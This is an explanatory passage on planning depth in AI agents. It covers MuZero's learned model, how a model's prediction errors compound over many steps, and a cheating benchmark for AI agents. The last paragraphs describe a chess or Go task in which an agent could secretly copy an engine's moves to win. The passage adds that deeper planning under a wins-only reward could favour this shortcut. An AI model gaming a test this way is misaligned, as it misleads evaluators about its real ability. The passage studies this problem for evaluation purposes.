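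MuZero partly avoids this problem by learning a model. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the model doesn't have to reproduce everything the agent sees, as long as planning with it leads to the same choices as planning in the real task. But the standard bound assumes an exact model. If a learned model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it predicts an entire 50-step sequence correctly only about 60% of the time. At some depth, another step of search may therefore add more error than it removes.

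Outside games, an agent's possible actions may also be too varied to list. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat on tasks, includes a task in which an agent must win a chess or Go game from a favorable position. Besides making moves, the agent can take notes, open files, send requests to other software and restart the game up to six times. A chess program in the same position would choose from about 35 moves. One step for such an agent could be a chess move, a request or a single written word, so its planning depth can't easily be compared with a number of plies.

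The same test shows how hard it can be to define success. Its designers want to measure the agent's own playing ability, but the instructions don't explicitly forbid using a chess or Go engine. An agent that found an engine and copied its moves would win without showing that ability. If the reward counts only wins, planning further ahead could make the agent more likely to find this shortcut.
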